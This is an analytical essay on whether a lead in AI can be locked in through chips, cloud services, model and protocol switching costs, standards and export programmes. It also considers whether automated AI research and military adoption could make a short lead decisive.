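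Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta, which selects kernels for them. PyTorch can use AMD's kernels as well as Nvidia's, so an ordinary model will often run on AMD's chips with few changes. Switching from Nvidia is much harder for a developer that has written its own kernels, because the fastest way to divide up the work depends on details of the chip, such as how much memory sits next to each processing unit. The developer also has to replace the software that coordinates thousands of chips during training, and find out why the new chips sometimes give slightly different results.

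Small losses of speed are expensive at this scale. Suppose a rival's chips have the same price and rated speed as Nvidia's, but the developer's software gets 20 percent less work out of them. A $4 billion cluster of the rival's chips then does as much work as $3.2 billion worth of Nvidia's, so the rival has to charge over 20 percent less before the developer gains anything by switching.

The largest developers can afford to switch chip suppliers because they spread the cost of new software over billions of dollars of computing. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. AI may also make switching cheaper for everyone else, because models can write kernels and computers can test them automatically for correctness and speed.

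Export controls weaken this form of lock-in. Chinese developers who can't count on getting Nvidia's chips have to do the work of leaving CUDA whether they want to or not. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips within China. Buyers in other countries stay with American chips partly because they have little else to buy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that Huawei's main AI system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, which would put off buyers in places where electricity is scarce.

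### Cloud services

A company that rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google usually keeps its customer records there too. Moving 1,000 terabytes out costs $50,000 to $90,000 at typical list prices of 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, and in 2024 all three companies agreed to waive the fee for customers who leave completely. Rebuilding programs that depend on one provider's databases and teaching staff to use another's cost far more. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched each year.

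This benefits the three companies, which together have more than half of the world market. It doesn't favour any particular AI model, because cloud companies sell many. Amazon's Bedrock service offers DeepSeek's models as well as Anthropic's, so a customer can switch between them without moving its data.

### Models and the protocols around them

The request format that OpenAI introduced has become a de facto standard, and many companies that host models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, accept it. To try another model, a programmer changes the address, the access key and the model's name, adjusts some of the instructions, and checks whether the answers are still good enough.

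Models are easier to replace than chips because a program that uses a model doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. A kernel is fast because it fits one chip's design, whereas any good model can handle a request to summarise a contract. Rhodium Group reports that many companies already use several models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, sends its engineers' requests to cheap Chinese open models by default and keeps the best models for harder work such as planning. With this and four other measures, it nearly halved its AI spending while its AI use was growing quickly.

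Models also need a way to use other software, such as a calendar or a company's stock records. The most widely used method is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. Each tool provides a list of its functions, describing what each one does and what information it requires. The model reads the list and writes a request, which the program running the model passes to the tool. Connecting 5 models to 40 tools would take 200 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 45 with one, because each model and each tool needs to support the protocol only once.

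This is a network effect, but it doesn't tie users to Anthropic, even though Anthropic designed the standard. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within about five months, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. A company that has connected all its tools through the protocol can switch from Claude to another model more easily because it keeps the connections.

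### What could make leaving expensive

Applications are harder to replace than models because people's work comes to depend on them. Salesforce, for example, sells software for managing customers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) run on either Salesforce's own models or other companies'. Salesforce can change the model without its customers having to do anything, but a customer leaving Salesforce must move its records, rebuild its agents and teach its sales staff a new system.

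Model developers would like the same hold on their customers and might get it in several ways. A chatbot that has stored a user's preferences and past work is more useful than one that has to start again. Companies can build agents on a developer's platform, but the agents' permissions and working steps may not transfer to another platform. Companies can also pay a developer to adapt a closed model to their business, but the developer keeps the adapted weights, so a company that leaves has to pay for the work again.

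Rules can make switching suppliers even harder. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it reassessed, and replacing the model inside a hiring or credit system could well count as a substantial modification. Government buyers often accept only services that have passed a security review, which can take a year or more. Such rules protect whichever supplier is approved first, even if its model is no longer the best.

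A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on an American model. A Chinese model that does the job equally well would cost $250,000 a year, so switching would save $62,500 a month. If changing and testing the code costs $75,000, the company recovers that in about five weeks. If it also has to rebuild its agents, retrain its staff and get a regulator's approval, bringing the total to $1.5 million, it takes two years to recover the money. By then it will probably want to replace the model again, so it may decide to keep the American one.

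A leader that wants to lock in its customers should therefore care more about how many organisations have built costly processes around its products than about how many people use its chatbot. Model developers have only begun to create this kind of dependence. Large customers have good reason to resist it, because they saw the risk in June 2026, when an order made Anthropic switch off two models.

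### What formal AI standards cover

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and the American national standards body serves as its secretariat. Its standards mostly concern terminology, management and testing. One, ISO/IEC 22989, defines terms such as "machine learning" so that buyers and sellers mean the same thing by them. Others cover the quality of training data and ways to test a neural network's reliability.

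The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the committee published in December 2023. A company that follows it has to set a policy for AI, make named people responsible, assess the risks, keep records and fix problems. It can then pay an independent auditor to certify that it does. The standard doesn't require any particular model, chip or method, so a bank can meet it with an American model, a Chinese one or one it trained itself.

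This gives the countries that write AI standards much less control than GSM gave its designers. A phone that didn't meet the GSM standard could not connect to the network, but an AI model works equally well whether or not its developer uses the official definition of "bias". Developers also don't need a patent licence to follow a standard for keeping good records. An AI standard can add to a supplier's costs or help it win a contract, but it can't stop a rival's product from working.

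European standards will matter more because they are linked to a law. A company that follows an official European standard for the AI Act will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. It can show compliance in other ways, but they are slower and riskier. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it is mainly about managing an organisation's own risks, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people affected by AI.

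CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they agreed on a faster procedure, aiming to publish the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A leader hoping to lock in its models through these committees would have had to wait through several generations of models for a first text.

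NIST is now working on standards for AI agents, where a common technical design matters more. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering security and how agents work together. NIST also asked for comments on how a computer system should identify an agent and check what its owner has authorised it to do. If a bank in Brazil and a supplier in Japan want their agents to sign a contract, each agent must prove who it acts for in a way the other accepts. A standard for doing this would be more like a telephone standard than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 is. A company could profit if the standard required its patents or its identity service. But developers have so far preferred open protocols, and a company with a closed one would have to persuade them to give up something that already works.

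### Can governance rules tilt the market?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn against dismissing formal rules. Between 2023 and 2025, China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a plan to help other countries build AI skills, and a global action plan. At the United Nations, it presents itself as a provider of AI for developing countries, while the United States has been wary of international negotiations. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of China's approach to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise costs and create political dilemmas for American companies.

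The argument depends on the details of Chinese regulation. China regulates what data developers may use in training, what a model may generate, and how a service must be registered and reviewed before the public can use it. A Chinese government think tank has published a safety benchmark that tests, among other things, how models handle sensitive political subjects such as territorial claims. If another country adopted similar rules, a Chinese developer would already have the filters and paperwork, while an American developer would have to create them and might have to explain at home why its model avoids certain subjects abroad.

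The mechanism is plausible, but it is weaker than a technical standard. An American company willing to pay for compliance can still sell its model, and one set of filters may serve several countries. Wong and Fedasiuk also accept that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, though they think it can still improve China's reputation. Power over the rules also comes mainly from having customers that companies want to reach. The European Union does not lead in AI models, but it could write the most detailed AI law of any large market because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. A developing country that copies China's rules still controls access to its own customers, so it keeps that power.

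Standards may give China more of an advantage in the networks that connect robots and factory machines. Rhodium Group reports that Brazil, India and countries across the European Union have signalled that they will follow China in using the upper part of the 6 gigahertz radio band for mobile networks. The United States has reserved the whole band for Wi-Fi. Manufacturers have to design radios for the frequencies each country allows, so Chinese suppliers could sell the equipment they make for their huge home market in all these places. This would help China sell connected machines, and perhaps the AI inside them, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to use a Chinese language model.

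### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most direct American attempt to lock in a lead was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains how it divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners | Almost unrestricted |
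| 2 | Most of the world | Limited numbers, with conditions |
| 3 | China and other countries under US arms embargoes | Effectively none |

The basic limit for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 of the best chips of the time through 2027. Data centre companies could get more if they accepted strict security conditions, including submitting a plan to limit Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The Framework also restricted exports of the weights of the best closed models.

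Rhodium Group infers that one aim of the policy was to make other countries depend on American infrastructure and follow American standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. This was quite a sensible plan for lock-in, because it used the layer where the United States was strongest and was timed for an opportunity that would not last. But it also limited how much most of the world, including some members of the European Union, could buy from the United States, which gave those countries a reason to look for another supplier.

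Nobody can say whether the Framework would have worked. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it in November 2026, noting that it had never been enforced.

Since then the United States has made separate agreements with individual countries. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, twice the Framework's basic limit for a whole country, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate there. The agreement has conditions on security and customer identity checks. Such agreements can tie a country to American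 chips for years by offering it more than it could get elsewhere.

The US government also uses trade negotiations to keep Chinese chips out of other countries. It has made some trade deals conditional on the other country following US export controls, which in its view rule out Huawei's AI chips. Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group found that these efforts faded because buyers feared how the US would react. Rhodium expects this pressure to become less effective if China can make enough chips to export in large numbers.

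### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program because the government officially calls AI "Super Intelligence". The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) describes the programme's goal as global infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values", which is close to a definition of a standards advantage.

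Groups of companies could apply between April and June 2026, and each had to offer every layer, meaning hardware, data services, models, security and applications. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the department received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, and that officials warned they didn't have enough staff for the growing work of promoting American exports.

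On 16 November the department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. American trade officials will offer foreign governments and companies a menu of the groups' packages. The groups get diplomatic support, faster decisions on export licences and help in applying for federal loans. But IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection gives a group access to government support, not a contract. Sixteen months after the president's order, the programme had produced a list of packages to sell. The Qatar agreement came a week after the selection but was a separate deal between the two governments.

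Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single foreign deal, in which they have to supply only the layers the customer wants. This should make the programme more useful to customers but weaken lock-in, because a government that can buy American chips without American models or applications will often do so.

The AI exports programme should be judged by the sales it adds. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Microsoft and IBM were selling to foreign governments long before it existed, so a diplomat's introduction to a customer Microsoft already knew would add little. A loan would add a sale if it made a data centre possible in a country that would otherwise have bought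 from Huawei.

### China's packages

China offers models that anyone can download, along with networks, devices and training. Its telecommunications companies are especially important because they can supply nearly every part of a country's network in one package, often with a subsidy. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing hopes to persuade users of Chinese models to buy Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres.

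Manufacturing may strengthen this strategy. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), cheap open models help Chinese companies use AI in factories, warehouses and robots, which then produce real-world data. If that data leads to better industrial AI, China could sell the machines and the models together. A factory can't replace 200 robots from one supplier as easily as it could replace a chatbot.

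China also promotes its AI through its embassies. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts embassy announcements of cooperation on AI, such as research projects, investments, student programmes and conferences, between 2015 and May 2025. Chinese embassies published 401 and American ones 304. The gap widens to 1,257 against 473 if each country in an announcement is counted separately, because China's announcements more often involved several countries. A single lecture counts as much as a major agreement, so the figures measure diplomatic activity and not its results.

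China can't supply enough AI chips with its packages because it can't make enough for its own companies. A country that wants a big AI data centre soon therefore has to use American chips, even if it prefers Chinese networks and models.

### What users have chosen

Wang and Siler-Evans also studied how quickly users will try a rival's model. For each month from April 2024 to August 2025, they compared visits from 135 countries to the websites of 7 American and 13 Chinese AI services. The visit counts came from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic by sampling data from devices around the world.

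DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, and their share of all visits rose from about 3 to 13 percent. By August the share had fallen to between 6 and 7 percent. The Chinese share was higher in 2025 than in 2024 in all 135 countries. In Yemen it rose from 5 to 35 percent, and in the United States from 0.4 to 4.4 percent.

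Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that switching costs are low and that the American lead is fragile. The first conclusion needs some care, because many people probably tried DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. Visits to American services kept rising while DeepSeek's traffic surged. The figures show that it is easy to start using a second chatbot. DeepSeek also kept little of its new share, as one would expect if switching is easy in both directions.

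The researchers considered other explanations and mostly ruled them out. Chinese models cost developers between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so most people never saw the difference. Chinese models supported nearly as many languages as American ones, and the researchers doubted that embassies influence which chatbot people use. Poorer countries adopted Chinese models more, but income per person accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries (a correlation of −0.25). The researchers think the main reason was that DeepSeek's model had become good enough.

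Website visits leave out mobile apps, downloaded models and programs that send requests to a model directly. These last two are how most organisations build AI into their work, so the study says least about the users whose commitments matter most for lock-in. Other measures give China a much larger share:

| What was measured | Chinese share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI websites | 6 to 7% | August 2025 | Wang and Siler-Evans |
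| Text processed through OpenRouter | about 16% | August 2025 | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | up to nearly 30% | reported December 2025 | Shah |
| Downloads of open models from Hugging Face | 41%, against 31% for the United States | 2025 | Rhodium Group |

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through a single account, so its customers have made switching easy for themselves. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, reports OpenRouter's figure as a share of global use, but it covers only use through OpenRouter. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models, and its figure leaves out the closed models that American companies prefer to sell. One user may also download the same model many times. Even so, Chinese models evidently do best among people who build their own products.

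Developers who build on a supplier's model don't seem to be locked in either. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes how the developer of Sunflower, a model for Uganda's languages, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but chose Google's open model Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, could fit on a phone and could learn to handle speech, which is important where many people can't read. The developer had to repeat the training but could presumably reuse the text it had collected.

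Developers have made more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. This looks like a large network effect, since a popular model attracts more advice and software. But Munga argues that African developers choose models they can afford, access and control, and that they would choose American ones that met these needs. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) similarly want the United States to support open models and encourage companies to release them under generous licences. If they are right, the popularity of Chinese models with developers is no more secure than the popularity of American chatbots with users.

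### Chinese models on American chips

Feldgoise and colleagues show that countries that buy American chips often don't go on to use American models, although American export policy assumes they will. Data centre owners rent out their American chips to companies that offer whatever models customers want. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers run Chinese models on its chips.

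The Chinese developers can earn money from this too. Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate an agreement with it if they offer Kimi K3 to others. If a business in São Paulo pays an American company to run Kimi K3, part of the money might therefore go to Nvidia for the chips and part to Moonshot for the model. The United States would keep most of its advantage in chips and cloud services, but American model developers would gain nothing. The November rule on data centres doesn't prevent this, because it restricts computing power for Chinese companies and the customer is Brazilian.

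Feldgoise and colleagues call this a contradiction in American policy, because success in chips undermines the goal of leading in models. The conflict arises because Nvidia's chips can run almost any model, and buyers would value them less if they ran only American ones. China has the reverse problem, since the popularity of its models hasn't led to many sales of Huawei chips.

The US government could ban American cloud companies from offering Chinese models. Customers could still download the models and run them on American chips in their own data centres, or rent computing power from a company in another country. To stop that, Washington would have to make every foreign buyer of American chips promise not to run Chinese models, and then check what they ran. Many buyers would see that as a reason to order Chinese chips as soon as enough were available.

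## Whether a short lead could be enough: automated AI research and military use

A lead of a few months is too short to tie most customers to one supplier. It might still be long enough to build an AI that no follower can match, or to win a war. In either case, rivals' ability to copy AI would hardly matter, because their copies would arrive too late.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to start improving itself very quickly. He wanted democratic countries to be well ahead when it did, partly so that they would have time to be careful.

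### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, think the right strategy depends on facts that nobody knows yet. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Foreign Affairs published in January, they ask three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself, or will it stay uneven and level off for a while?
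- Are breakthroughs hard or easy to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and imitating the leaders?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman don't discuss lock-in as such, but the last column of the table follows from what they expect in each world.

| World | Progress | Copying | China | What they expect | Could a leader lock in its lead? |
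|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race | Yes, but the leader might be China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top | Yes |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread to many countries and groups | Probably not |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American monopoly | Only by stopping others |
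| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race | Partly, if customers commit early |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead | Yes |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI abroad | Only where switching is costly |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Competition like that over 5G | Only where switching is costly |

Whether a short lead is enough depends most on how easy copying is. If copying is hard, a leader has a fair chance of keeping its lead even without superintelligence. Otherwise, it needs customers who can't easily leave, or some way to stop other countries from building their own superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman raise this last possibility without saying what it would involve, but it might mean sabotage or war.

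One world can also turn into another. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, they expect China would start racing almost immediately. They advise the government to plan for the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against the most dangerous worlds, and watch the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment.

Copying has been fairly easy so far for companies with enough chips and skill, since the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind. But Sullivan and Feldman mention an extreme case in which AI begins to improve itself and nobody can catch up with the leader. Copying could then become nearly impossible even if export controls and security stayed the same.

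### How a lead might widen itself

The argument has five steps:

1. The leader trains a model that can do much of an AI researcher's work, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.
2. It runs many copies of the model, and its research speeds up.
3. Its next model therefore arrives sooner. That model is a better researcher, so the work speeds up again.
4. A follower that is several months behind has no such model yet, and the gap grows while it waits.
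5. By the time the follower can copy the leader's model, the leader has a far better one.

If this happens, Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* predicts that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea will never catch up. The first three steps have already begun to some extent, but the last two depend on what followers do in the meantime.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively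 credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers go faster, so the company evidently thinks it knows something about automating research that its rivals don't.

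Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from methods that get more out of it. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

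Finding better methods takes research work and also computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives both equal weight,

speed of discovery = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

Discovering methods three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much research work. Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

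Workers' own estimates of how much AI increases their productivity are often too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a broader survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

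AI is much better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the company's best model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researchers' choice 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

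OpenAI's figures also vary by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. By type of task, their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

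Some researchers suspect hype. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that big AI companies were all boarding the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he expected progress to continue but saw nothing transformative. Both were responding to Anthropic's own figures. METR's study is harder to dismiss, though its redactions leave some doubt.

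### What could hold the speed-up back

Speeding up one part of a job makes the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the job takes 28 percent of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

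Computing power is another limit. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, and a large training run still takes weeks or months even if AI wrote the code quickly. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

Nobody knows how soon these limits will slow progress. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. The change rests largely on METR's study,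 so it isn't independent evidence that the study is right.

Anthropic takes the effect seriously enough to slow itself down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he wants the law to set speed limits that would prevent full self-improvement. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. If a new model arrived every three months, each would be unavailable for this research for about 15 percent of its time as the newest model. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the wait would slow them only a little, and Amodei calls it a small first step.

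Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

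### Followers automate too

A follower can use AI for its own research, which changes the argument more than any of the limits above. In the invented example below, the leader starts six months ahead. Its pace doubles immediately and then doubles again every six months. Levels are measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months from now | Leader's level | Level and lag of a follower that automates equally well | Level and lag of a follower that doesn't automate |
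|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0, six months behind | 0, six months behind |
| 6 | 18 | 6, six months behind | 6, six months behind |
| 12 | 42 | 18, six months behind | 12, nine months behind |
| 18 | 90 | 42, six months behind | 18, twelve months behind |

A follower that automates equally well goes through the same acceleration six months later, so it stays six months behind. But the gap in capability grows from 6 to 48, because the leader gets more done in six months than it used to. Customers who only need a certain level of quality wait no longer than before for the follower to reach it, but in a war the larger capability gap might matter enormously.

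The measured lag suggests that Chinese developers have also sped up. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, so a follower that began that year six months behind and kept to the old pace would have ended it nine months behind. Estimates since July put the best open models four to seven months behind, but these estimates are too rough to confirm this and leave out unreleased models.

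American companies are also automating their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If automation lets a leader widen its lead, this may happen first among American companies. One of them could then lock in a lead over the others as well as over China.

China's shortage of chips might prevent its developers from automating AI research as well as American developers. The United States has about six times as much computing power. In Cotra's simple model, a developer with six times the computing power for experiments and the same amount of research work makes discoveries about 2.4 times as fast. If AI does the research, the amount of research work also depends on computing power, and the advantage rises to six times. The computing figures are national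 totals, not any one company's resources, but the calculation shows how automation could hurt China. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and that advantage matters less when chips can do their work.

Followers have some advantages too. They can repeat the leader's discoveries instead of making their own, and they can rent its models to help with their research. Theft could become more valuable, because a stolen model that can do research would give the thief some of the leader's research speed-up. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe even the weights.

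### How armed forces take up new technology

A lead that doesn't widen could still be decisive if a military used it before others caught up. However, the country that invents a weapon often isn't the one that uses it best. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but the American and Japanese navies used carriers much more effectively in the Second World War.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive, and few countries managed to pay for them and also train pilots, promote officers who understood aviation and stop planning around battleships. Suicide bombing was cheap, but it required armed groups to recruit and plan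 differently, and some long-established groups never took it up.

The first armed force to use an innovation will have only a brief advantage if the innovation is cheap and fits the way armed forces already work, because many others will soon have it too. The advantage can last for decades if adopting the innovation takes a lot of money and reorganisation. In that case, an established power may fall behind a newer one that has fewer existing practices to change.

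Any government that can buy a few dozen good chips can run an open model, so cost won't keep many armed forces from using AI. Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that military AI will spread faster if it comes mainly from commercial technology, and that purely military systems will be harder to copy. That leaves organisation as the main barrier for most countries.

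Jeffrey Ding's economic theory emphasises the wide use of a technology over its invention, and in *Engines of Power* he and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to war. They argue that military theorists have concentrated on narrow innovations such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, whereas general-purpose technologies affect nearly everything an armed force does. In their account, these effects come late, often indirectly through a more productive economy, and favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

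Their main case is electricity. Armies were using the telegraph in the 1850s, but radar came into service only in the late 1930s. In between, electricity changed how ships aimed their guns, how submarines moved under water and how factories made weapons. No single one of these changes was the electrical revolution in war, and a country six months ahead in building generators would have gained very little from its lead.

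AI could spread through armed forces faster than electricity did, because a new model can run on computers they already have. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. But an army could install a model that quickly without having reorganised to make use of it.

Cyberattacks may be the main exception, since a small team can use a new model without waiting for new weapons or units. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix them. Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. A government that found such flaws first could exploit them until its targets installed fixes, so a lead of a few months might be enough for one very damaging campaign.

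### What an armed force needs besides a model

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 with software that looked for objects in drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how an American army corps later tested a version that combined many kinds of intelligence on one screen. With it, about 20 people could match the work of a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Reaching that point took years of exercises, in which soldiers and programmers repeatedly changed the software and the way the unit worked.

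Much of this effort goes into things the best model doesn't provide. A model that recognises tanks needs pictures from the force's own sensors, including tanks under netting, in snow and after a shell has hit them. The enemy will also try to fool it. Ukraine's years of recent combat footage give it an advantage that neither the United States nor China can easily buy.

Military computers often hold secrets and have no connection to the public internet, so engineers have to install a model directly on them. Commanders in the field may also need a model that works when the enemy has jammed their communications. A smaller model on a laptop can then be more useful than the best model in a distant data centre.

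Testing and training take longer still. A targeting mistake can kill civilians or a country's own troops, whereas an office worker can correct a bad summary. A model that is right 99 percent of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Testers have to find out when those mistakes happen, and soldiers have to learn when to distrust the model. Some of the testing has to be repeated for each new model, which partly cancels the benefit of having the newest one.

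Faster military adoption can outweigh a lead in models. Suppose one country's companies are seven months ahead, but its army takes 18 months to put a model into regular use. A rival army that takes nine months will be using an equally good model 16 months after the leading companies had theirs, two months before the first country's army.

### Suppliers that set conditions

A military also needs a supplier willing to serve it on acceptable terms. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, but the company wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But Segal points out that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. He sees the decision as an attempt to punish the company and intimidate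 others.

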